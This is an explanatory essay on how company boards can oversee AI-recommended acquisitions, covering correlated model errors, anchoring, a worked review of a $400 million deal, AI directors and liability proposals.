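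Better evidence comes from recruitment, where people also choose from a list that somebody else has cut down. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. But AI, which the researchers call an "invisible architect", was defining job qualifications, writing interview questions and scoring guides, filtering applicants and summarising interviews.

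One recruiter could "almost blindly" send forward the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to do. Another recruiter gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. The study shows that people can feel fully in charge while relying on criteria and summaries they haven't checked. It didn't measure whether AI changed who got the jobs, and recruiters handle far more candidates than a board does.

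In the sample schedule, the board sets the criteria before the search starts, and the head of acquisitions has to give reasons for exclusions. Having managers name their own candidates before they see the AI's list can also help, because the AI can then add to their ideas without replacing them.

The company can also have someone examine a random sample of the rejected companies. If the AI wrongly dropped 10 of the 195, a sample of 20 has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If it wrongly dropped only one, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect a bias in the AI, for example against firms with short websites, but it is unlikely to find a single wrongly rejected company.

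### Small choices that add up

A manager who approves a £2 million purchase on an AI's advice is well within the sample limits. Twelve such purchases in a year cost £24 million and could take the company into a new market without the board discussing it. This was always possible, but an AI that can quickly find and value small companies makes it easier to do by accident.

Caledonia's limit rightly covers any "series of linked transactions", but the document doesn't define "linked". A company could count deals as linked if they have the same seller, market or purpose, and could also cap total spending on acquisitions that the board hasn't seen. An AI can keep the running total, but somebody outside the acquisitions team should decide which deals count towards it, because the team has a reason to treat each deal as separate.

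A series of choices can add up to a strategic decision even if none of them is a purchase or looks strategic on its own. At One NZ, marketing teams began by using agents to create content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions that raises new questions about governance.

Schrage and Kiron describe a pharmaceutical company where an AI agent at first produced alternative revenue forecasts. For a time, finance managers working with the agent made the best forecasts. Later the agent did better without them, and the company gave it the authority to set revenue projections. The article doesn't name the company or give accuracy figures, but giving the agent this authority may well have been sensible for routine forecasting.

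Using those projections to value targets would be riskier. The AI would in effect be setting the most the company could justify paying, although nobody had decided to give it a say in acquisitions. The sample schedule therefore requires the finance chief to approve the forecasts behind each valuation, even if an AI produces them for other purposes without approval.

### Checks that fail together

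A company may ask one AI system to value a target and another to check the valuation for mistakes. The check helps much less if both systems tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Matches were more common between models from the same provider, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

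Forecasting is closer to what a buyer does. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

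That conclusion is probably too strong. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasters reasoned independently. The models are also old. But the basic problem remains. In September 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reported correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge that graded work against written criteria. The correlation persisted with each vendor's higher-tier models.

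The cost of correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose that one checker misses a share *a* of bad deals and another misses a share *b*, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The table shows what different second checks would add to an AI system that misses 20% of bad deals. The figures are hypothetical.

| Second check | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
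|---|---|---|---|
| A fully independent model | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| A similar model from another company | 20% | 0.6 | 13.6% |
| The same model again | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| A person working from the original documents | 30% | 0.1 | 7.8% |

The person in this example is a worse checker than the similar model but adds more, because the person makes different mistakes from the first system. That advantage disappears if the person reads only the first system's summary. Even without reading it, people may share some of the models' biases. Spiro found that human forecasters before ChatGPT's release erred on similar kinds of questions to the models, although this comparison covered only five categories.

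An authority schedule should therefore specify what makes a check independent. The checker should use evidence that the first system didn't have, such as calls to the target's customers, because coming from a different supplier is not enough. People should also form their own view before they read the AI's.

### When shareholders use AI too

A shareholder vote on an acquisition is meant to be a check from outside the company. Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies and can't study every proposal, so many have relied on voting recommendations from two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. AI is now changing this arrangement.

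Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, had replaced both advisers with its own AI-driven platform, Proxy IQ. According to Private Banker International, the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. In September, Glass Lewis merged with Clarity AI, which brings sustainability data and AI to the combined firm, as Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*.

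In a speech in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly of the US Securities and Exchange Commission encourages the use of AI for voting. He imagines an AI agent that reviews hundreds of voting documents and recommends votes at almost no cost, and he says people need to review its output. But he also points out how much effort it takes to override a default vote, and an AI's recommendation could easily become the new default.

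A merger could then pass through management, the board and the shareholders while similar models advise all three. If those models share a flaw, such as relying too heavily on forecast synergies, three approvals could provide little more of a check than one. A company could even test drafts of its merger document on popular models and revise it until they recommended approval.

AI could also make shareholder votes more independent. Two advisers were already shaping the votes of many investors, which was a strong source of correlation. An investor that builds its own system may reach different conclusions, but how different depends on the underlying model and data, which investors have little reason to disclose.

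*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes language models that learn each fund investor's preferences and represent them in corporate votes. These representatives could reflect real disagreements between investors, for example about profit and the environment. But if they all ran on the same model, they might still make the same mistake about whether an acquisition target is worth the price.

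## How would a board properly review an acquisition that an AI recommends?

Suppose a chief executive brings the board an AI-written memo that recommends buying a smaller listed competitor for $400 million. The AI estimates that the target is worth $300 million as a standalone company and that synergies would add $150 million in present value. The total is $450 million, so the buyer would gain $50 million.

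The synergies have to cover the $100 million that the buyer pays above the target's own value. The buyer must therefore achieve 67% of them (100 ÷ 150) to break even.

| Share of synergies achieved | Value of the synergies | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150m | +$50m |
| 80% | $120m | +$20m |
| 67% | $100m | 0 |
| 60% | $90m | −$10m |
| 50% | $75m | −$25m |

The gain would also disappear if the target on its own were worth 17% less than $300 million. But directors can check that value against the target's share price and audited accounts. The synergies exist only in a forecast, so the board's main task is to test that forecast.

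Buyers' synergy forecasts have a mixed record. Ellahie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Merger Synergy Disclosures Credible?*, studied 12,176 American acquisitions announced between 2004 and 2021. About a quarter of buyers wrote down goodwill within three years, admitting that an acquired business was worth less than their accounts showed. The rate was 2.9 percentage points higher for buyers that had announced a synergy figure. That difference is small, and a recession can also cause a write-down. But the larger the synergy figure, the more likely managers were to lower it later.

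The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2004 that about 60% of mergers delivered nearly all the planned cost savings, while about a quarter of the estimates were at least 25% too high. If the synergies in the example fell short by 25%, the buyer would still gain $12.5 million. But only $100 million of the $150 million in synergies comes from cost savings, and the rest comes from extra sales, which are harder to predict.

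### Directors record their own view

Before the directors see the memo, the company secretary gives them a short factual brief on the target, without the AI's valuation or recommendation. Each director privately writes down the most they would pay, a range for the synergies, and the most likely reason for the deal to fail.

This step is meant to limit anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have already seen. In an online experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that estimates stayed closer to a number shown before the relevant facts than to one shown afterwards. On average, the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved their estimates about halfway to the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate.

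However, a trial that compared the two orders directly found no clear benefit from answering before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with help from a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so staying close to its answers did them little harm, but a board can't assume that an AI's acquisition memo is equally reliable.

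The stronger reason for private notes is that they preserve directors' independent judgments. If six of eight thought the synergies would be below $100 million, the chair should know this before a polished memo changes their minds.

The directors should not show these notes to the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some doctors pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A director who gives the AI an opinion may get the same opinion back and mistake it for confirmation.

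Directors may also make their ranges too narrow. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Nobody seems to have tested this on company directors, but a board could try it with little effort.

### Staff trace the figures

Next, staff who did not work on the deal check the figures that most affect the price against contracts, accounts and payroll records. They should open each document the AI cites, because a document may exist without supporting the figure. They don't need to check every figure, since a small error in the legal budget, for example, would not change the decision.

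In the example, they find that $10 million of the cost savings would come from closing a warehouse that the target already plans to close. The target's $300 million value already includes this saving, so the AI counted it twice. Removing the duplicate lowers the synergies to $140 million and the gain to $40 million.

Staff should also ask the AI the same question several times. Everett and colleagues saw their system suggest different diagnoses for identical cases. If the synergy estimate ranges from $110 million to $150 million across runs, the directors should see the whole range.

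No experiment appears to have tested this kind of tracing on acquisition memos. The closest evidence concerns due diligence as a whole. *M&A Due Diligence, Post-Acquisition Performance, and Financial Reporting for Business Combinations* (Wangerin, 2019) found that buyers who did less due diligence had lower profits afterwards and were more likely to write down goodwill. But Wangerin inferred the amount of due diligence from how long deals took, and companies that rush may also be worse managed.

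### Someone who knows the business rebuilds the estimate

Tracing a forecast to its sources does not show whether it will come true. The board therefore asks someone who has run similar operations to estimate the synergies from scratch, without seeing the AI's total. This person should not stand to gain from the deal.

In the example, the head of operations knows that one factory's lease prevents an early closure, which reduces the cost savings from $90 million to $80 million. Many of the customers the AI expected to buy more already buy from both companies, so the extra sales are worth $25 million instead of $50 million. These corrections reduce the synergies to $105 million and the gain to $5 million.

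The head of operations could be wrong, and language models have beaten managers at some business forecasts, so the board should ask why the two estimates differ. Here the AI did not know about the lease or the shared customers, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure. The case for it would be much weaker if the head of operations had only a general feeling that the AI was too optimistic.

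A board can also check a synergy forecast against comparable deals. Bernile and Bauguess (2011), in *Do merger-related operating synergies exist?*, split managers' synergy forecasts into a part predictable from the deal's characteristics and a remainder. Companies performed better after a merger when the predictable part was larger, but the remainder made no difference. A buyer can therefore start with what similar deals achieved and ask for a specific reason to expect more.

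Evidence from Britain suggests that outside scrutiny helps. Since 2013, Rule 28 of the Takeover Code has required independent accountants and financial advisers to report on a bidder's synergy figure and its assumptions if the bidder pays in shares. Ellahie and colleagues compared such deals with similar American ones and found that, after the rule took effect, bidders that published a synergy figure when buying British companies became much less likely to write down goodwill than their American counterparts. The estimated effect, about 39 to 47 percentage points over three years, is so large that its direction is more believable than its size. The rule may have worked partly by discouraging companies with weak forecasts from publishing them.

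### Someone argues the case against

In the example, the board asks a sceptical director to argue against the purchase. The director points out that the target's largest customer can end its contract if the target is sold. Losing that customer would cut the target's own value by $20 million, and the deal would then lose $15 million.

A director who really doubts the acquisition is a better critic than a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the group's preference whatever they believe. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. The chair can use the directors' private notes to see who has doubts.

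If nobody doubts the acquisition, the person assigned to argue against it needs time to develop a serious case. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an investment firm's review process. After the firm chooses a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, then defends the memo under questioning. Nemeth calls this "a clone of authentic dissent". The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the firm would have done without the memos.

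Another option is a premortem, in which the group imagines that the deal has failed and lists possible reasons. *Improving Planning*, a thesis that tested the method on teams of army cadets, concludes that it can reduce overconfidence and produce more reasons why a plan might fail. But Gandhi (2021) urges caution about its side effects after four studies with more than 2,300 participants in total. *The premortem*, by Collins, describes a 2016 experiment that measured how well teams worked together and what they thought of the method. Those measures don't show whether the teams' plans improved. A premortem is an easy way to collect objections, but there is little evidence that it leads to better acquisitions.

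More disagreement is not always better. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which combines data from 78 articles, notes that four decades of research had produced no consistent findings on whether disagreement about strategy helps companies. Opposition can also damage relationships. Corporate Board Member's *Should Boards Use The ‘Devil’s Advocate’ Strategy?* quotes a governance specialist who advises rotating the devil's advocate role so that no director becomes known as "the chronic dissenter".

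### Can an AI play devil's advocate?

In Birchall's article, a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI to argue against every deal. The head of Diligent, who told the story, says this lets boards avoid "awkward" arguments because nobody at the table has to play devil's advocate.

If an AI opposes every deal, its opposition doesn't help the board tell good deals from bad ones. Its specific objections can still be valuable if somebody checks them. "Integration may be difficult" applies to almost any acquisition, but a contract clause that lets the largest customer leave could change the price. The director could ask the AI for its strongest objection and the evidence that would settle it.

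Avoiding awkwardness may also leave the directors feeling that they have heard the opposing case, even though nobody in the room believes it or will press it if the chief executive gives a weak answer.

The best evidence in favour comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group had to share it to find the right answer. Without help, 32.6% of the groups unanimously chose the best candidate. This rose to 56.5% when an AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement.

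Boards have a similar problem, because one director may know the target's industry and another may know its lenders. But the experiment tested all three kinds of help together, so we can't tell how much the devil's advocacy contributed. The comparison groups also had no facilitator, and a good chair might have helped them as much as the AI did.

An AI can also make it easier for junior people to disagree, depending on how it is used. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone, but its effect on decisions seemed subtle. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups of three senior members and one junior member. When the AI made its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and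 members were more satisfied. When it also passed on the junior member's objections as if they were its own, that member participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. This is another reason to let a finance chief with doubts write to the board directly.

### A second model or a human opponent?

A second AI model can read thousands of contracts and draft objections within an hour, but it may share the first model's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on about 5% of the items, far more often than independent errors would produce. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high confidence, although this part of the study used only 46 questions.

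Among the models that Kim and colleagues compared, one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

A second model may still help directors think for themselves. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time. People did better with three advisers than with one, but five didn't help any further. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement caused confusion. These were simple prediction tasks, such as guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the participants were not directors.

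A human opponent reads more slowly than an AI one and may share some of the model's biases, but can visit a factory, call former customers, and remember a similar deal that went wrong. The human also has a reputation at stake and can answer for the argument afterwards. No study seems to have compared human and AI opponents on real acquisitions.

The board can use both a second model and a sceptical director. In the example, the second model searches thousands of contracts and finds the customer's right to leave. The director asks the customer whether it would use that right, decides how serious the risk is, and presents the case to the board.

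### What would change the recommendation?

The board then asks the chief executive what would make them advise against the deal. If the answer is "nothing", the analysis is not the real reason for buying.

Directors can test the AI in a similar way by changing its inputs. For example, they could tell it to assume only 60% of the synergies, which would make the deal lose $10 million. If the AI still recommends buying at $400 million for the same financial reasons, its recommendation doesn't depend on its own figures.

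The evidence for such questions is indirect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step changed felt more helpful to them but worked less well, and asking both kinds of question may have been no better. A board should therefore start by naming the assumptions, and should not judge a "what if" discussion by how useful it feels.

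In the example, the chief executive would advise against buying at $400 million if the largest customer was likely to leave. A lower price or a commitment from that customer would make the deal more attractive.

### The vote

The directors can approve the deal, refuse it, or send it back for more work. An AI's confident recommendation may make it harder for them to admit that more work is needed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants in one comparison withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to 7%. A chair can make it easier to send a deal back by asking whether the directors know enough to decide before asking whether they want to buy.

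In the example, the board sends the deal back. It sets a maximum price of $375 million and asks for a written commitment from the largest customer. The seller accepts the lower price, the customer agrees to stay, and the directors approve the purchase by seven votes to one.

| Stage | Target's own value | Synergies | Price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's memo | $300m | $150m | $400m | +$50m |
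| After tracing the figures | $300m | $140m | $400m | +$40m |
| After rebuilding the estimate | $300m | $105m | $400m | +$5m |
| If the largest customer leaves | $280m | $105m | $400m | −$15m |
| Deal approved by the board | $300m | $105m | $375m | +$30m |

Each director also writes a short reason for their vote. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a similar requirement on 129 students who received both sound and flawed AI suggestions about their writing. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who did not. The students who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%).

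Students who gave reasons were therefore about 4.2 times as likely to reject a flawed suggestion as a sound one, compared with 1.8 times for the others. In the earlier example with 30 bad deals in every 100, a board needed a ratio of about 1.9 for its review to break even before costs. Nobody has shown that written reasons would help directors as much as students, and many of the students' reasons were shallow. A later reader could check a reason such as "I expect at least $100 million of synergies because the cost savings alone come to $80 million", but would learn very little from "strong strategic fit".

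### What the record should hold

The company secretary keeps a record that lets someone who was not involved reconstruct the decision.

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| System and version | The name and version of each model, its settings, and the dates of use |
| Questions put | Every instruction, including who wrote it and whether it mentioned a price |
| Answers | All drafts and repeated runs, including those that nobody used |
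| Sources | The documents the AI could read, and those it could not |
| Changes made by people | Synergies cut from $150m to $105m, with names and reasons |
| Directors' first views | The private notes, with the time of each |
| Dissent | The case against, and the reasons for the one vote against the purchase |
| Decision and reasons | A maximum price of $375m, the customer's commitment, and each director's reason |
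| Forecasts to check | $80m of cost savings and $25m from extra sales, with yearly targets |

If the chief executive told the AI to justify a price of $400 million, the record should show it. The system should save the questions and answers automatically, so that an executive can't delete them as Changhan Kim did at Krafton. Directors and managers should assume that an opponent in court may read the record, since legal privilege may not cover it. This could make them more guarded, which is a drawback, but a company that keeps no record will find it harder to show that its directors used their own judgement.

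There is no good evidence that keeping such a record by itself improves a decision. Its main benefits are that somebody can question the decision-makers later and that the company can compare the forecasts with the results.

### Checking the result afterwards

One year and three years after the purchase, internal auditors compare each forecast with what happened. Suppose that at three years they put the cost savings at $75 million and the extra sales at $10 million, for total synergies of $85 million. The company then has a gain of $10 million at the price it paid, but would have lost $15 million at the original price of $400 million.

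The comparison also shows that the AI overestimated the extra sales by $40 million and the head of operations overestimated them by $15 million, so the next sales forecast from either deserves closer examination. The auditors should also look at similar companies, because a recession could reduce sales even if the original forecast was good.

One acquisition provides little evidence of an adviser's skill, but it involves dozens of smaller forecasts, such as the savings at each factory or the sales to each large customer. Checking these gives the company evidence much sooner than counting good and bad deals. One event can upset many forecasts in the same deal, so 50 forecasts from one deal provide much less evidence than 50 from separate deals.

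Ellahie and colleagues found that the link between announced synergies and write-downs was weaker for buyers that had published more synergy figures. Those buyers may have learned from experience, or companies that forecast well may publish more often.

The share price on the day of the announcement cannot replace this review. In Ellahie and colleagues' data, investors reacted more favourably to larger synergy figures, even though companies were more likely to fall short of them.

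Companies face little outside pressure to check whether they achieved the synergies they announced, and American accounting rules don't require them to report it. Of 1,678 completed deals with a published synergy figure, managers gave updated numbers on earnings calls in only 673 over the next three years. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes accounting rules used in many other countries, has proposed that companies report whether their most important acquisitions meet their original targets. But the proposal would require a later report on synergies only if achieving them was one of the main objectives or targets. According to the IASB's *Goodwill and Impairment*, the IASB discussed the performance information again in September 2026 but made no decision.

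The company should also follow the deals it rejected, whether the AI or the directors turned them down. If the target stays independent, its later profits help show whether the estimate of its standalone value was right. If a rival buys it, the price and any write-down offer some clues. This is only a partial check, because nobody can observe the synergies the company itself would have achieved.

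### What survives in a fast auction?

A full review might take three weeks, and a rival could buy the target in that time. Suppose that 70% of the deals an AI recommends would gain $50 million each and the other 30% would lose $40 million each. Buying all of them would gain an average of $23 million per recommended deal. If a review stopped half of the bad deals and none of the good ones, the average would rise to $29 million. The company could then lose about 20% of its deals to faster bidders, good and bad alike, before the review stopped being worthwhile. That limit would be lower if the review also blocked some good deals.

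Research suggests that a review can be too slow as well as too hasty. Wangerin found that competition led buyers to do less due diligence, which was associated with worse results. *Comprehensive vs. Speed* (Hennig, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study of 501 acquisitions, found that investors reacted best to a moderate speed, and that the best speed depended on how complex and changeable the industry was. The study did not measure how the deals turned out.

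If the seller allows only four days, the board can shorten most steps without abandoning them.

| Step | Full review | Four-day auction |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' own views | Factual brief and private notes | Keep; it takes less than an hour |
| Tracing | Every figure that drives the price | The five largest figures |
| Rebuilding the estimate | Operations, comparable deals and outside accountants | One expert for a day, using comparisons prepared in advance |
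| Case against | A memo written over several days, and perhaps a premortem | One page by a named person, with objections drafted by a second model |
| What would change the recommendation | Full discussion of the assumptions | A maximum price and any conditions |
| Vote and record | Written reasons and full record | Keep, with one or two sentences per director |
| Later review | After one and three years | Keep, and add the checks there was no time for |

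The private notes matter more when time is short, because *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists under time pressure anchored more strongly on the AI's advice. The rebuilt estimate matters most, since the whole gain depends on it. The board can save time by collecting evidence on comparable deals, choosing its experts and agreeing on its criteria before any auction begins.

If nobody has time to test the synergies, the board can still bid, but it should pay for only part of them. Counting half of the AI's $150 million in synergies would limit the bid to $375 million. The company would lose some auctions this way, including some worth winning. But the winner of an auction is often the bidder with the most optimistic forecast, and a board that hasn't tested its forecast can't tell whether it is that bidder.

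## Should people keep the final say if the AI becomes the better judge?

A board's review adds value only if the directors can improve on the recommendation. Nobody has shown that AI systems judge whole acquisitions better than experienced directors do, but language models already beat managers at some business forecasts. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. That is an easy standard to meet, since the AI only has to beat the weakest director. If AI systems do become the better judges, the case for human approval will have to rest on more than accuracy.

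### Proposals for AI directors

Petrin (2019), in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that software will replace corporate boards and later managers. Commentators broadly agreed that AI would take over administrative work, such as scheduling and reporting, but disagreed about work that needs judgement. Petrin expects machines to match people at both. Software would first combine the contributions of several directors in a "fused board", then take over the managers' work too. Boards exist largely to monitor managers who may serve themselves, and Petrin thinks properly programmed software would make this monitoring much less necessary. He does not say that companies ought to make this change. It would reunite the initiation and ratification of decisions, which makes sense only if the software serves nobody's private interests.

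*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024) proposes, more modestly, that AI systems join boards as independent directors, because truly independent people are hard to find. They would always be in the minority, and shareholders could sue them. Heminway, a law professor who also sits on boards, reviews the proposal in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026) and is not convinced enough to suggest it to those boards. But Heminway asks how different Li's AI directors would be from the public chatbots that directors already use. AI directors would have a vote, though a minority vote seldom decides anything, as SKAI's position shows. How the AI is chosen and tested is a more important difference and may favour Li's proposal, because a company would have to choose and test an AI director, whereas directors may now be using chatbots that nobody has tested.

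Lawyers disagree about whether the law should continue to require human directors. Daeenabi, in a note for the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that the usual justifications for the requirement fail. Ponßen (2024), in *Der Menschenvorbehalt*, defends it. Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, points out that company law controls directors through duties such as good faith, which assume human beliefs and motives. Möslein (2025) suggests updating these duties and making AI decisions more transparent. New rules would also have to specify which decisions an AI may make and who may overrule it, because a duty of good faith doesn't settle either question.

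Calling VITAL a "director" can also mislead. According to Möslein, it helped approve two investments, in Insilico Medicine and Pathway Pharmaceuticals, but the people working with it treated it as an observer, and it never became a director under Hong Kong law.

### When the weaker judge has a veto

The main argument for giving AI more authority is that human vetoes can lose more money by blocking good deals than they save by blocking bad ones, especially if the AI is very good at judging deals. Shareholders could reasonably ask why they should lose money to keep directors involved.

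One reply is that a right to refuse does little harm until somebody uses it badly. A board could keep the final say but agree to refuse a deal only on certain grounds, such as a fact the AI didn't have, a legal problem, a possible loss the company could not survive, or a conflict with the company's values. Directors with other doubts could question the AI and the managers. This would prevent many bad vetoes, although a director who dislikes a deal can often find a permitted reason to oppose it.

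Such a board would approve most deals because it trusts the system. Its approval can still be a judgement about the system, but only if the board has evidence of how well the system performs.

### Who chooses the AI?

*Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2020) criticises the habit of comparing supposedly perfect machines with fallible people. Its main argument is that technology does not remove conflicts of interest, because people still design, sell and choose it. Suppliers have a reason to please the executives who they know will choose their product. If managers control the software that sets their pay, it will produce the package that suits them best. Similarly, a chief executive who wants to make acquisitions could choose a valuation system that tends to give high estimates of synergies.

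Directors may also find this kind of influence harder to detect. Enriques and Zetzsche note that good boards have learned to question figures selected by the chief executive, but may be less suspicious of figures from a machine that seems objective.

However, an AI's bias can be easier to test than a person's. A board could give a system the same deal 100 times, changing only the chief executive's preferred price, and see whether the valuation moves, which it can't do with a finance chief. But the test is useful only if the directors, or someone independent of management, can run it on the system the company uses. Conflicts of interest are therefore a good reason for independent directors to choose, instruct and test the AI, but not a decisive reason to deny it authority.

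This also limits Li's claim that AI directors would be independent. ECGI's *AI Directors and the Independence Illusion* argues that the legal meaning of independence depends heavily on judges' discretion, for example in deciding which friendships compromise a director. An AI has no such friendships, but it may still not be independent, because its supplier may want the company to renew the contract.

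Enriques and Zetzsche's doubts about the technology are less convincing today. They thought machines could not exercise discretion, partly because they were considering algorithms that give yes-or-no answers, but current language models can work with vague standards. They also argued that past data cannot show whether a company should enter a new market. That is often true, but human directors have only past data too. They accept that software should be judged against human performance rather than perfection, and that software which handled unforeseen situations better than human boards "would justify algorithmic boards".

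### Choices that a forecast cannot settle

Suppose one acquisition would gain the buyer $40 million and close a factory with 200 workers, while another would gain $30 million and keep the factory open. An AI can calculate that the second deal costs $50,000 per job saved, but no forecast can show whether the owners should accept that cost. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar conflict over AI itself, which may increase profits at employees' expense.

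Petrin responds that software could pursue several goals at once, within limits that people set. A board could decide in advance to give up as much as $60,000 to save a job, and the AI would apply that figure consistently. Such a board might be more honest than directors who never state a figure. But Enriques and Zetzsche argue that companies leave many such questions open because nobody can foresee every situation. A fixed figure would not settle how the AI should treat a factory that is the only large employer in its town.

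The AI could refer unusual cases to the board, if it recognised them. The argument from values therefore supports human control over goals and exceptions more strongly than human approval of every deal. It also doesn't show that directors should decide, since shareholders usually elect them and the town has no vote.

### Could someone else bear the liability?

Even if no director makes the decision, shareholders and creditors still need someone they can hold accountable for a bad deal. When a company overpays for an acquisition, making the company liable does little for its shareholders, because the compensation would come from a company they own. Company liability is more useful to outsiders, such as suppliers.

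The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) with a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The owner would have to keep enough capital in the AIC to cover its liabilities and leave a minimum amount set by the state. In return, the owner would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts, except in cases such as fraud, wilful violations of law, and knowingly or carelessly letting the AIC operate outside its stated purpose. Courts would presume that the AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, so they would not have to establish its actual intent.

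Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that businesses run by AI will appear anyway, so the law should give injured parties something to sue. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect the owners from liability. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it. Enriques and Zetzsche's question about who controls the technology therefore applies here too.

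The bill would also exempt many of the scheme's records from public disclosure, making it harder for outsiders to learn from the experiment. Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026), but Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects that to happen next year. In October, the chair of the US House Oversight Committee asked the state for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

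The AIC suits a small business better than a listed company. A single owner chooses the AI and loses the capital if it fails, much as Skyfall AI would with the business it plans to buy. A listed company could own an AIC, but its human directors would still have to answer to thousands of shareholders for that choice.

Petrin thinks shareholders and companies will probably be able to sue the AI's developer instead, under something like product liability. This would work well if the software had a clear fault, such as counting the same saving twice. But a sensible acquisition can lose money, so a loss doesn't prove the software was defective. Developers would also try to limit their liability by contract.

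An insurer could charge companies more for using poorly tested systems, which would give them a reason to test. But it would need data on past losses to set a fair price, and large acquisitions provide very little. A flaw in one popular model could also produce claims from many companies at once.

Any of these arrangements might compensate people who lost money, but accountability, as Bovens defines it, also requires someone to explain and justify the decision. An insurer can cover losses from a bad acquisition without knowing why the company made it, whereas a director can at least explain why the board trusted the system, and can lose their seat if the explanation is poor.

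### When many companies make the same mistake

Suppose each of 20 companies has a 10% chance of making a disastrous acquisition. If their judgements are independent, there is almost no chance that all 20 will make one. If they all follow one model with the same blind spot, all 20 could make one 10% of the time. In both cases the average number of disasters is two and each company's own risk is 10%, so no company has much reason to avoid the popular model, but investors who own shares in all 20 lose the benefit of spreading their money.

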